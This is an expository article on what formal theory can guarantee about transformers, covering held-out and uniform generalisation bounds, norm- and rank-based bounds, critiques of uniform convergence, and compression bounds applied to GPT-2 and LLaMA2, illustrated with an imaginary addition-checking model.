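# What formal theory can guarantee about transformers: generalisation bounds, certification and interpretability

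## What do a generalisation bound and a certificate each promise?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until it predicts a large body of text well, and the trained model also predicts new text well. Mathematicians have tried to prove why this happens and to prove properties of particular trained models, and most of their results are either generalisation bounds or certificates. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, a trained model's average loss on new data, or how much higher that loss is than on its training data. A certificate is checkable evidence that a stated property holds for one given model, under stated assumptions.

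Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks generalise better than classical theories can guarantee or explain. They expect progress to come more from accurate predictions of average behaviour, as in physics, than from rigorous worst-case bounds. Rigorous results are still attractive because their conclusions hold whenever their assumptions do. The difficulty is then working out exactly what those conclusions cover.

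### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of size *V*. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the revision at layer ℓ as a sum:

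$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At each position *t* the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then compares the query at *t* with the keys at all positions up to *t*:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

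Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The softmax function produces the weights by turning any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The attention output at *t* is the weighted average $\sum_s a_{ts} v_s$, multiplied by one more learned matrix. A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, side by side. The feedforward part then processes each position separately, multiplying by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplying by a second matrix. The softmax denominator has one term for each token attended to, and no weight is ever exactly zero, so a longer input tends to dilute attention.

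After the last layer, a final matrix gives every vocabulary entry a score, called its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, 2024). Training lowers the next-token loss, which is $-\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ averaged over positions. The loss is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes essentially the whole design in about 50 lines of pseudocode, compared with thousands of lines of real source code.

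### Loss on the sample and loss on new data

Suppose a model is trained on *n* examples drawn independently from a single distribution. Its average loss on those examples is its training loss. Its average loss on new data from the same distribution is its population risk, which nobody can observe directly. The generalisation gap is population risk minus training loss.

A generalisation bound assumes that the examples are independent and that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on the Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter, where accuracy can change dramatically although both are in English. This mismatch between the data a guarantee assumes and the data the model is used on is called distribution shift, and the theorems below do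 not cover it.

Neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other, so they can't be treated as independent examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore count each document as one example and average the loss over its tokens. A corpus of billions of tokens then has only as many independent examples as it has documents. The simplest theorems also need a loss with an upper limit, which the next-token loss lacks. For a first calculation, the usual substitute is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Averaged over a document, it is the share of tokens for which the model's top-ranked guess is wrong.

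The running example is a small imaginary model that checks additions. It reads a line such as 555+446=1001 and answers "right" or "wrong". Its population risk under the 0-1 loss is the probability that it answers incorrectly on a line drawn from the distribution of additions its users submit.

### A finished model and a held-out test

Fix a model *h*, finished before anyone looks at the test data, and draw *n* fresh examples. Write $Z_i$ for the loss on example *i*, $L(h)$ for the population risk and $\hat L(h)$ for the average of the $Z_i$. The $Z_i$ are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean $L(h)$, so the test behaves like *n* tosses of a biased coin. The worry is that a lucky run makes the model look better than it is. For any ε and λ above zero,

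$$P\big(L(h)-\hat L(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(L(h)-Z_i)}\;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}$$

The left-hand inequality is Markov's (a positive quantity rarely exceeds its mean by a large factor), and independence is what lets the expectation split into a product. The other inequality needs only that each $Z_i$ lies in an interval of length 1. Choosing λ = 4ε makes the right side as small as possible and leaves $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This is Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states for variables with any finite range. Set the result equal to a tolerated failure probability δ, solve for ε, and with probability at least 1−δ

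$$L(h)\le \hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0122. If the addition checker gets 3% of its test wrong, its population risk is at most about 4.2%. Bounding the error in both directions replaces 1/δ with 2/δ, which increases the margin from 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set, so up to one test set in twenty may give an estimate that is off by more than the margin, and there is no way to tell from the data which ones do.

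No property of the model appears in the formula. A transformer with billions of weights and a three-line script get the same 1.2 points.

### The price of choosing after seeing the data

The training loss cannot be used in the same formula, even though training data are far more plentiful than test data, because training chose the model using the training examples. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, explains the problem in terms of bad datasets. For each fixed model, a small collection of datasets makes it look much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality limits the size of each collection but does not determine which datasets belong to it, so it does not rule out that every training set is a bad one for the model trained on it.

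Memorising is the extreme case of a gap between training loss and population risk. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) train small transformers to add, using 1 to 4 million training questions per run. There are 10 billion possible five-digit questions. A checker that memorised a training set of that size and tossed a coin on everything else would have zero training loss and a population risk close to one half.

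The repair is to demand that the guarantee hold for every function the learner could have returned. Call that set the hypothesis class *H* and suppose it has *M* members. Allow each member a failure probability of δ/*M*. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of these allowances, which is δ (probabilists call this a union bound). So with probability at least 1−δ, for all *h* in *H* at once,

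$$L(h)\le \hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Choosing among *M* candidates adds the ln *M* term to the bound, which widens the margin only a little when *M* is modest. If someone trains 100 checkers and keeps the one that scores best on the 10,000 test examples, the margin is 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.2. With a million candidates it would be 2.9. The same correction applies to any test set that has influenced a choice. Seldin stresses that calling some data a test set does not make the estimate unbiased if the results were used to pick the model.

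A language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each belongs to a finite class with at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ members, so ln *M* is about 7.8 × 10¹⁰. With 10 million training documents, the square root is about 62. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model's error rate on new documents exceeds its error rate on the training documents by at most 62. Two error rates can never differ by more than 1, so this bound gives no information.

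Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues set the threshold at an error of 1−1/*V* for the top-ranked token, or log₂ *V* bits per token for the logarithmic loss, where *V* is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, those are 0.99998 and 15.6 bits. For a checker with two equally common answers, the threshold is one half. A vacuous bound is still true, and it is no evidence that the model generalises badly. This bound is vacuous because there are too few documents. Bringing the square root down to even 1 would take about 39 billion, roughly one for every three bits of weights. The count behind the bound treats every setting of the weights as an equally likely outcome of training, which is clearly too pessimistic. Other bounds shrink ln *M*, for instance by counting only the length of a model's compressed description.

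### Measuring is not explaining

The same model can thus have a held-out guarantee good to 1.2 points and a training-data guarantee of 62. Nagarajan argues that training-data bounds are still worth studying because the held-out bound explains nothing. It accounts for the model's success on unseen data only by pointing to its success on other unseen data. The puzzle is how training produced a model that works on unseen data using only the training examples. Nagarajan therefore holds that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, but warns in a footnote that the thesis later questions this rule.

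From a high held-out score, the addition checker's owner can infer that training did not end in the memorising solution, which fits the training data just as well. The score does not explain what about additions, the network or the training procedure ruled memorising out. Generalisation theory is an attempt to find that reason.

Whether the absence matters depends on what the bound is for. Nagarajan's thesis separates bounds meant to explain generalisation from bounds meant to predict performance or improve a training method. For prediction, a held-out test is precise, and its main drawback is that it uses labelled data that could have gone into training. For explanation, Nagarajan accepts a bound that is numerically far too large if it rises and falls with the true gap as, say, the training set grows or the labels get noisier. This standard is reasonable but lenient, because a quantity can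 track the gap without being related to what causes it.

### Average, region, length, mechanism

Everything so far concerns an average over a distribution, but certificates often concern something else. A phrase like "provably reliable" can refer to at least four kinds of claim: claims about the average over a distribution, every input in some region, every input length, or the computation inside the model.

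A guarantee about average error allows failures on rare inputs. Suppose the checker handles ten-digit additions perfectly except for the longest carry cascades, in which a carried 1 makes a column summing to 9 carry as well, and this repeats across successive columns. Quirke and colleagues put the deepest cascades at about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit questions, so the checker's population risk on random questions is at most about 0.0003. A test of 10,000 examples would contain about three deep cascades, and about one test set in twenty would contain none. The average guarantee holds in either case, yet anyone who knows about cascades can make the checker fail at will. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that methods based on sampling may miss rare events. Worst-case guarantees cover those events, but the report adds that they are hard to obtain for large systems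 and need assumptions about the environment.

A guarantee for every input in a region requires no assumption about how inputs are distributed. The region can be continuous, such as all slight perturbations of one input, or a finite list, such as the 10 billion five-digit additions. If the list is short enough, one can run the model on every input. *Spec2Weights* (2026) does this for some small networks whose weights a language model writes from a specification. In one that computes the day of the week, the language model first wrote a wrong constant, and the certificate showed that the answer for every date was off by a day. Any held-out test would have caught that error, but enumeration also catches errors that a sample misses. Quirke and colleagues test each of their adders on a million questions, and even a perfect score there would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 30,000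 wrong answers among the 10 billion. A guarantee for a region also still holds when the input distribution shifts, as long as the new inputs stay inside the region, so a certificate for five-digit additions establishes nothing about six-digit ones.

Correctness can end abruptly as inputs get longer. A shortest-path network in *Spec2Weights* is right at 4,096 and wrong at 4,097, exactly as the paper's algebra predicted. Correctness can also decline gradually. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), which studies how language models get sums wrong, traces many mistakes to a type of carry it calls "close carries", and proposes that a model fails at each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of getting *n* of them right is then $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so with an illustrative *p* of 1%, a model would get every close carry right in 86% of typical 75-digit sums, but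 in only 22% of 750-digit sums. This one-parameter formula often matches the observed mistakes, though several language models do better than it predicts at the final close carry. A checker that works out the sum itself would also become less reliable as sums get longer, and a good average score on short additions would not reveal this.

A claim about the computation inside a model can be true even if the model gives wrong answers, and false even if it gives right ones. Quirke and colleagues discuss an earlier one-layer transformer that adds with 99% accuracy. They describe it as adding the two digits in each column, adding 1 if the column to the right produces a carry by itself, and keeping only the last digit. For 555+446, this rule gives 0901, which is what the model outputs, but the correct sum is 1001. A checker built on this network would reject the correct sum and accept the wrong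 one, as the description predicts. Conversely, a lookup table of all five-digit sums would pass every regional test, but any claim that it propagates carries would be false.

Quirke and colleagues use experiments to support their account of how their own deeper and far more accurate adders work. In one five-digit model, they kept the 48 of 152 components that their account calls for and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its baseline accuracy, while keeping a random set of 48 components retained none. With a harsher replacement method, the 48 components they had identified retained 62%. This is good evidence that those components perform most of the computation. It is not yet a certificate, because the score depends on how the other components are disabled and the experiment does not bound the model's behaviour on untested inputs. Quirke and colleagues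 also do not extend their account to frontier language models, which, by their reading of other work, add using a mixture of lookup tables and estimates of magnitude.

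## How much do parameter counts and weight sizes explain?

The finite-class bound gave a margin of 62 because it counted every setting of the weights as a separate function. Many of those settings compute almost the same function, and the count becomes infinite if the weights are real numbers. Learning theorists therefore measure a hypothesis class by what its members do on the data, using how well the class can fit random labels and how many functions it contains up to a small tolerance. The bounds for transformers differ mainly in whether they limit these two quantities by the number of weights or by their size.

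### Fitting coin tosses

Take the *n* training inputs, discard their labels, and toss a fair coin for each one to get a sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$. The Rademacher complexity of a class *H* is the best match that any member achieves with the tosses, averaged over the tosses:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big]$$

For functions that output +1 or −1, complexity ranges from 0 for a class with one member to 1 for a class that can reproduce every pattern of tosses. Suppose coin tosses relabel a list of additions as "right" or "wrong", and the checker in the class that best fits each set of tosses agrees with 60% of the new labels on average. The complexity is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

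Truong (2024), in *On Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers*, gives the standard consequence. If the loss never exceeds *c* in size, then with probability at least 1−δ every *h* in the class satisfies

$$|L(h)-\hat L(h)|\le 2\mathcal{R}_n(\ell\circ H)+4c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\ell\circ H$ means that the complexity is that of the losses. A class that can fit any labels has complexity one half under the 0-1 loss, so the right side exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous. This is the usual situation. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that practical deep networks easily fit random data. A useful bound needs a smaller class than "all networks of this shape".

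Nobody can compute the supremum directly for a transformer, so proofs use covering numbers. An ε-cover is a finite list of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of some function on the list, on all the training inputs. The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm replaces the ln *M* used for a finite class. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) use the result that if $\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le A/\varepsilon^2$ at every scale, the generalisation gap is at most about $\sqrt{A/n}$, up to constants and logarithms, so the main task is to find *A*.

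### Counting the weights

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that the VC dimension of transformers with *L* layers and *W* weights that read *T* tokens is at most of order *LW* log(*TW*), and they construct architectures that nearly reach this bound. The log *T* comes from attention, because each lookup selects one of *T* positions, which takes log₂ *T* bits to specify. Their theorem assumes hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions, because the exponentials in softmax lead to much worse bounds.

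For a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, *LW* is 224 billion, before multiplying by the logarithm and an unspecified constant, while the earlier example had only 10 million training documents. The lower bound means that some architecture and some distribution of inputs require roughly that many examples, so a better proof would not close this gap. If language models generalise from less, the reason must involve something besides the number of weights.

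### Limiting the size of the weights

Edelman and colleagues limit the length of each token's vector and the size of each weight matrix. One of their measures of size is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Their key step concerns softmax. If every attention score changes by at most η, the attention weights change by at most 2η in total, however many tokens there are. The error therefore depends on the worst token and does not accumulate over the input. A cover of the attention head then needs to be accurate on *nT* separate token vectors, and for linear maps of bounded size the log covering number grows only with the logarithm of that number:

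$$\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\;\lesssim\;\frac{(\text{a factor set by width and norms})}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln(nT)$$

With a million examples, lengthening the context from a thousand tokens to a million raises ln(*nT*) by a third, from 20.7 to 27.6. This assumes fixed position vectors. If training adjusts a separate vector for every position, the dependence on *T* could become linear.

The small dependence on length matters most for sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the inputs. For instance, whether the last digit of a proposed sum is correct depends on three characters of the line. Edelman and colleagues show that attention followed by a feedforward part can represent any function of *s* inputs out of *T*. The attention norms grow only with *s* and log *T*, although the feedforward weights may grow like 2ˢ. For small *s*, the number of examples needed to learn the function should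 then grow with log *T*.

Edelman and colleagues tested this on the AND of 3 hidden bits among *T* random ones. With *T* = 400 there are about 10.6 million possible triples, and each label provides at most one bit of information, so no learner can in general identify the right triple from fewer than 24 examples. In the runs they show, a transformer overfitted with 100 examples and found the rule with 200, and the number needed grew more slowly than *T*. The theorem does not prove that training will find the sparse function. Their transformers also learned the parity of 3 hidden bits, a problem that theory suggests requires something like exhaustive search, and they leave open why gradient descent succeeds on it.

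Trauger and Tewari (2024), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove even the logarithm of *T* from the bound by limiting the sum of the absolute values of each matrix's entries. The bound can still depend on length indirectly, through the norms. If all attention scores lie between −*c* and *c*, no token can receive more than $e^{2c}/T$ of the attention, so a head that must pick out one token needs larger query and key weights as inputs get longer.

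These bounds shrink like 1/√*n*. In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) aim for 1/*n*. They bound the excess risk, which is the learned model's population risk minus that of the best model in the class. They use offset Rademacher complexity, which takes how well a function *h* matches the coin tosses and subtracts β times the average of *h*². A function of typical size *c* can match the tosses by about *c*/√*n* through luck, and the subtraction removes β*c*², so the difference is at most 1/(4β*n*) whatever the value of *c*. With 10,000 examples, 1/*n* is 0.0001 and 1/√*n* is 0.01, but the new bound still multiplies 1/*n* by the logarithm of the covering number.

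The stated assumptions allow the absolute loss, for which the faster rate cannot hold in general. Suppose the input never varies, the label is +1 with probability ½+γ and −1 otherwise, and predictions lie between −1 and 1. If γ is about 1/√*n*, then *n* labels are not enough to tell reliably which sign is more common, and predicting the wrong one raises the expected loss by 4γ, which is also of order 1/√*n*. Under squared loss the same example does give 1/*n*, so it is safer to read the result as applying to losses with that kind of curvature.

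### What depth does to the bound

A small error in an early layer passes through every later layer, and each may enlarge it. If each of *L* layers can enlarge errors by a factor *C*, the norm-based bounds of Edelman and colleagues and of Trauger and Tewari contain a factor of about $C^L$. With *C* = 5 and 12 layers, that factor is about 244 million. The bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, so offsetting the factor would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ times as much data.

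Five is a reasonable value for the factor. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) gives a version of it for BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. For a layer with one attention head, matrices of spectral norm 1 and an activation function that does not enlarge errors, it comes to 1 + 4 = 5. By this formula, the spectral norms would have to be smaller than 1 to avoid the exponential growth, whereas Edelman and colleagues remark that norms of at most 1 are enough.

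Sakai and Imaizumi reduce the depth factor by describing each matrix through its singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions. Their measure is the Schatten quantity $\sum_i s_i^p$, with *p* between 0 and 2. At *p* = 2 it is the sum of the squared entries. At *p* = 0 it is the rank, the number of non-zero singular values. For a network of width *N*, each matrix contributes

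$$\Big(\sum_i s_i^p\Big)^{\frac1{p+2}}\,C^{\frac{Lp}{p+2}}\,L^{\frac p{p+2}}\,N^{\frac{p+1}{p+2}}$$

to the leading term, which also carries a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(nT)/n}$. The guarantee holds for all values of *p* at once, so one may choose *p* after training, separately for every matrix, at the cost of a small extra term.

In the example, the depth factor falls from 5¹² (244 million) to 5⁶ = 15,625 at *p* = 2, and disappears at *p* = 0. The proof for low rank shows why it disappears. About 2*rN* numbers determine an *N* × *N* matrix of rank *r*, and the covering term in the bound depends on the required precision only through its logarithm. The factor 5¹² therefore contributes only its logarithm, about 19, and the simplified theorem omits logarithmic factors.

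At *p* = 0 the bound is again close to a parameter count. For full-rank matrices, the leading term is $\sqrt{LN^2/n}$, and *LN*² is a third of the weights in the simplified network, which has three *N* × *N* matrices per layer. With 12 layers and width 768, *n* must exceed 7 million for the term to fall below 1, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Low rank reduces the count, but the finer detail of the singular values no longer affects it.

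Sakai and Imaizumi used public BERT checkpoints, with 2 to 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768, to compare how their bound and that of Edelman and colleagues grow with model size. They computed proxies for the leading factors of each bound, not the full bounds, and divided each curve by its value for the smallest model. The proxy for their own bound grew more slowly with both depth and width. The proxies leave out constants, logarithms, residual connections and layer normalisation, and Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be numerically vacuous at these sizes. The best choice was *p* = 0 for every matrix in every checkpoint, partly because BERT's design limits the rank of each attention head's matrices to 64. The experiment therefore supports the rank-based bound's scaling, but gives no evidence that tuning *p* for each matrix helps.

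### Counting tokens as data

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, also keep the depth factor inside a logarithm, and they count tokens as well as documents. They assume that the dependence between tokens fades exponentially with distance. For *K* sequences of *m* tokens, their bound on the excess risk is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{W}{Km}}+\sqrt{\frac1m}$$

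plus a term for differences between the sequences' distributions. With 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, the first term is 0.08. That looks far better than 62, but it leaves out constants, a logarithm that depends on the layers' norms, and a factor for how quickly the dependence fades. The fading assumption is also questionable for text, where a name on the first page can determine a word on the last. Li, Jiang and colleagues themselves leave its empirical verification to future work.

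They trained nine models of 2 to 310 million weights on Chinese text. Halving the number of sequences raised test perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, from 1.49 to 3.17, which is consistent with a bound that grows as the number of sequences falls. The bound also grows with *W*, yet the largest model had the lowest perplexity, 1.05 against 5.76 for the smallest. This doesn't contradict the bound, because excess risk is measured against the best model in the class, and a larger class usually has a better best model. But it means the bound can't show which size of model will predict best. Perplexities this close to 1 are surprisingly low for ordinary text, so the ordering of the results is more informative than their values.

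### Can uniform convergence explain generalisation at all?

The bounds on the generalisation gap above rely on uniform convergence, meaning they hold for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this approach can fail no matter how far one shrinks the class.

A stripped-down version of their linear example shows how. Each input has two parts: a signal *yu*, where *y* = ±1 is the label and *u* a fixed vector, and random noise *z* in a very large number of dimensions. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$. Multiply the classifier's score by the true label, so that a positive result means a correct answer. The result is approximately

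- $n|u|^2$ on a new example;
- $n|u|^2+|z|^2$ on a training example;
- $n|u|^2-|z|^2$ on a training example with the sign of its noise reversed.

New noise hardly affects the classifier's output, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If $|z|^2$ is larger than $n|u|^2$, the classifier correctly labels its training set and almost all new data, but mislabels every example in the reversed set.

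The reversed set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound can fail on only a small fraction of datasets, so it must also cover this classifier paired with the reversed set. On that set, the classifier's average loss is 1 while its population risk is below some small ε, a difference of more than 1−ε. Shrinking the class of classifiers does not help, because the argument uses only classifiers that gradient descent produces.

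Classical theory proves that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* argues that this result does not settle the puzzle, which is whether uniform convergence can explain why one particular algorithm generalises on one particular distribution.

A stronger reply is that the failure is harmless because the classifier looks much worse on the reversed set than it is, whereas users worry about a model that looks better than it is. In this example, population risk exceeds average loss by at most ε, because every classifier involved has a population risk below ε. But this argument assumes the low population risk it was meant to explain, and Rademacher complexity does not distinguish between overestimating and underestimating risk.

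Another way to avoid the objection is to prove a bound for a simpler stand-in for the trained model. In the example, deleting the noise part of the weights leaves a classifier that barely depends on the training set and gives the same answers as the original on the training data and nearly all new data. Nagarajan also concedes that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The objection therefore rules out one method of proof in particular settings with linear classifiers and simple neural networks, so some generalisation bounds for transformers may still be possible.

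### How the need for data grows

Even a vacuous bound can show how the data requirement changes with network size. The table gives the number of examples sufficient for a fixed accuracy, omitting constants and the remaining logarithms. The last three rows assume only a cap on spectral norms and follow the comparison by Sakai and Imaizumi.

| Result | Input length *T* | Width *N* and depth *L* |
|---|---|---|
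| Yang and colleagues, hard attention, unrestricted weights | log *T* | *L*²*N*² |
| Edelman and colleagues | log *T* | $C^{2L}L^3N^2$ |
| Trauger and Tewari | none | $C^{2L}L^3N^3$ |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | log *T* | *LN*² |

In every row, longer inputs require little extra data, while doubling the width requires at least four times as much. Doubling the depth multiplies the data requirement by 2 in the last row and 4 in the first, and the exponential dependence on depth in the middle rows comes from the method of proof. These results are upper bounds on the gap between training and test loss, so the actual gap can change differently. In experiments on a corpus of short stories, *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) finds that longer contexts substantially improve prediction but also widen the gap. The weak dependence on length also doesn't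 mean that a model trained on short inputs will handle long ones, since that is a distribution shift.

The table also leaves out the difficulty of the task. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers with limited numerical precision, and suppose that a smaller transformer could compute the target function. For a learner that may return any network fitting the data, their requirement grows like *LN*². For a learner that draws weights at random until a setting fits, it grows like

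$$L_tN_t^2+N N_t(L+L_t)$$

where $L_t$ and $N_t$ are the depth and width of the smaller transformer. Both requirements also include a vocabulary term. Take a network with 24 layers and width 1,024, and a target that 2 layers of width 64 could compute. Apart from constants and the vocabulary term, the requirement falls from about 25 million to 1.7 million. The saving arises because a simple function corresponds to many settings of a large network's weights, so a random draw is more likely to hit it. Nobody trains models by random draws, and the result bears on practice only to the extent that gradient descent has a similar preference.

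## Can compression give a meaningful bound for a real language model?

The finite-class bound gave each of the *M* possible models the same allowance for failure, δ/*M*. But the allowances only have to add up to at most δ, so anyone who expects training to produce simple models can give those models a larger share. Unlike the bounds based on parameter counts and norms, bounds of this kind are informative for language models with billions of weights.

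### Paying by the bit

Before seeing any data, give each model *h* a number *P*(*h*), with all the numbers adding up to at most 1, and allow *h* a failure probability of δ*P*(*h*). The earlier argument then shows that with probability at least 1−δ, for all *h* at once,

$$L(h)\le \hat L(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where Δ is the width of the interval in which the loss must lie. Setting every *P*(*h*) to 1/*M* gives back the finite-class bound.

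We can get suitable values of *P*(*h*) from a code that describes each model *h* in ℓ(*h*) bits, where no description is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin tosses, recorded as zeros and ones, begins with the description of *h* with probability $2^{-\ell(h)}$. It can begin with at most one description, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Setting *P*(*h*) = $2^{-\ell(h)}$ makes ln(1/*P*(*h*)) equal to ℓ(*h*) ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. Any compression program can provide the code, since a file of *C* bits needs only about 2 log₂ *C* more bits to mark where it ends.

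With a million training lines, an addition checker with a 1,000-bit description has a margin of 1.9 percentage points, however many weights it has. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because otherwise the trained model could be given the one-bit description "0". But the code can refer to anything else fixed in advance, such as the architecture or the random initial weights.

A PAC-Bayes bound extends the idea to a learner that returns a probability distribution *Q* over models. It slightly enlarges the confidence term and replaces ln(1/*P*(*h*)) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much *Q* differs from the preference *P*. The divergence is the average of ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)) when *h* is drawn from *Q*. If *Q* puts all its probability on one model, the divergence is ln(1/*P*(*h*)) again, which is why several of the papers below describe their compression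 bounds as PAC-Bayes bounds.

### Keeping the log loss finite

The next-token loss has no upper limit, so Δ is infinite. Lotfi and colleagues solve this by prediction smoothing. They mix the model's probabilities *p* with a uniform choice among the *V* vocabulary entries:

$$p_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V}$$

After smoothing, no token has probability below α/*V*, so the loss in bits lies in an interval of width log₂(1+(1−α)*V*/α). With a vocabulary of 50,000 and α = 0.01, the width is 22.2 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token. With α = 0.1, the width falls to 18.8 bits, but the added loss can reach 0.15 bits. One can pick the best α after training by including it in the model's description. The guarantee holds for the smoothed model, and the original model could still have an enormous loss on rare documents.

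### A compressed GPT-2

Lotfi and colleagues applied this bound to GPT-2 small, a 124-million-weight transformer, treating documents as the independent examples. When they trained the model normally and compressed it afterwards, the bound was 70.76 bits per token, which is vacuous because random guessing gives 15.62.

They therefore built compression into training. The starting weights come from a random seed, so describing them takes very few bits. Training may change certain weight matrices only by adding a product of two thin matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A fixed random linear map generates the entries of those thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers. Only the short list needs describing, and rounding each of its entries to one of a few values shortens the description further.

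The bound on this model's loss is 12.12 bits per token. The bound on the error rate of its top-ranked guess is 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but compression made the model much worse. Its loss on validation text is 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for a normally trained GPT-2, and it often writes ungrammatical text.

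The bound depends on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on the top-ranked guess became vacuous. The bound in bits does not get worse as the network grows, because the length of the short list can be chosen freely. Variants with 354 to 849 million weights have bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, all slightly better than the smallest model's, although the bounds for the top-ranked guess show no such trend.

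### Counting tokens instead of documents

A bound that counted tokens would allow much longer descriptions. In 2024 Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues proved one without assuming that tokens are independent, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Given the text so far, the actual loss on the next token differs from its expected value by an amount whose mean is zero. The running total of these differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of winnings in a fair game. Hoeffding's proof relies on independence, but taking the expectation one token at a time, starting from the last, gives essentially the same inequality, with *n* now the number of tokens.

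This made it possible to bound ordinary models whose only modification was rounding their weights after training. For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, rounded to 2 bits per weight and evaluated on a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound is 4.28 bits per token, against 14.97 for random guessing. For the 70-billion-weight version the bound is higher, at 6.39 bits, even though the larger model fits the text better, because its description is longer. At 2 bits per weight the description takes 140 billion bits, so the square root in the bound is about 0.20. Multiplying that by a loss range of some 20 bits gives a penalty of roughly 4 bits, compared with about 1.3 for the 7-billion-weight model.

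The new token-level bound covers less than the document-level one. It limits the expected loss averaged over the contexts in the data, with only the next token redrawn. It therefore does not rule out memorising where the context determines the next token. For the addition checker, the correct token after "555+446=1001" is always "right", so redrawing it changes nothing, and a checker that had memorised its training lines would score perfectly.

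Ordinary text is less predictable. Using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source of text, Lotfi and colleagues found that many contexts have several plausible next tokens, especially near the beginning of a text, so a model that had only memorised the observed continuations would do badly on redrawn ones. They also report that an estimate of the bounded quantity has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This is weak evidence, because larger GPT-2 models are more accurate, so nearly any measure that improves with size would correlate with accuracy.

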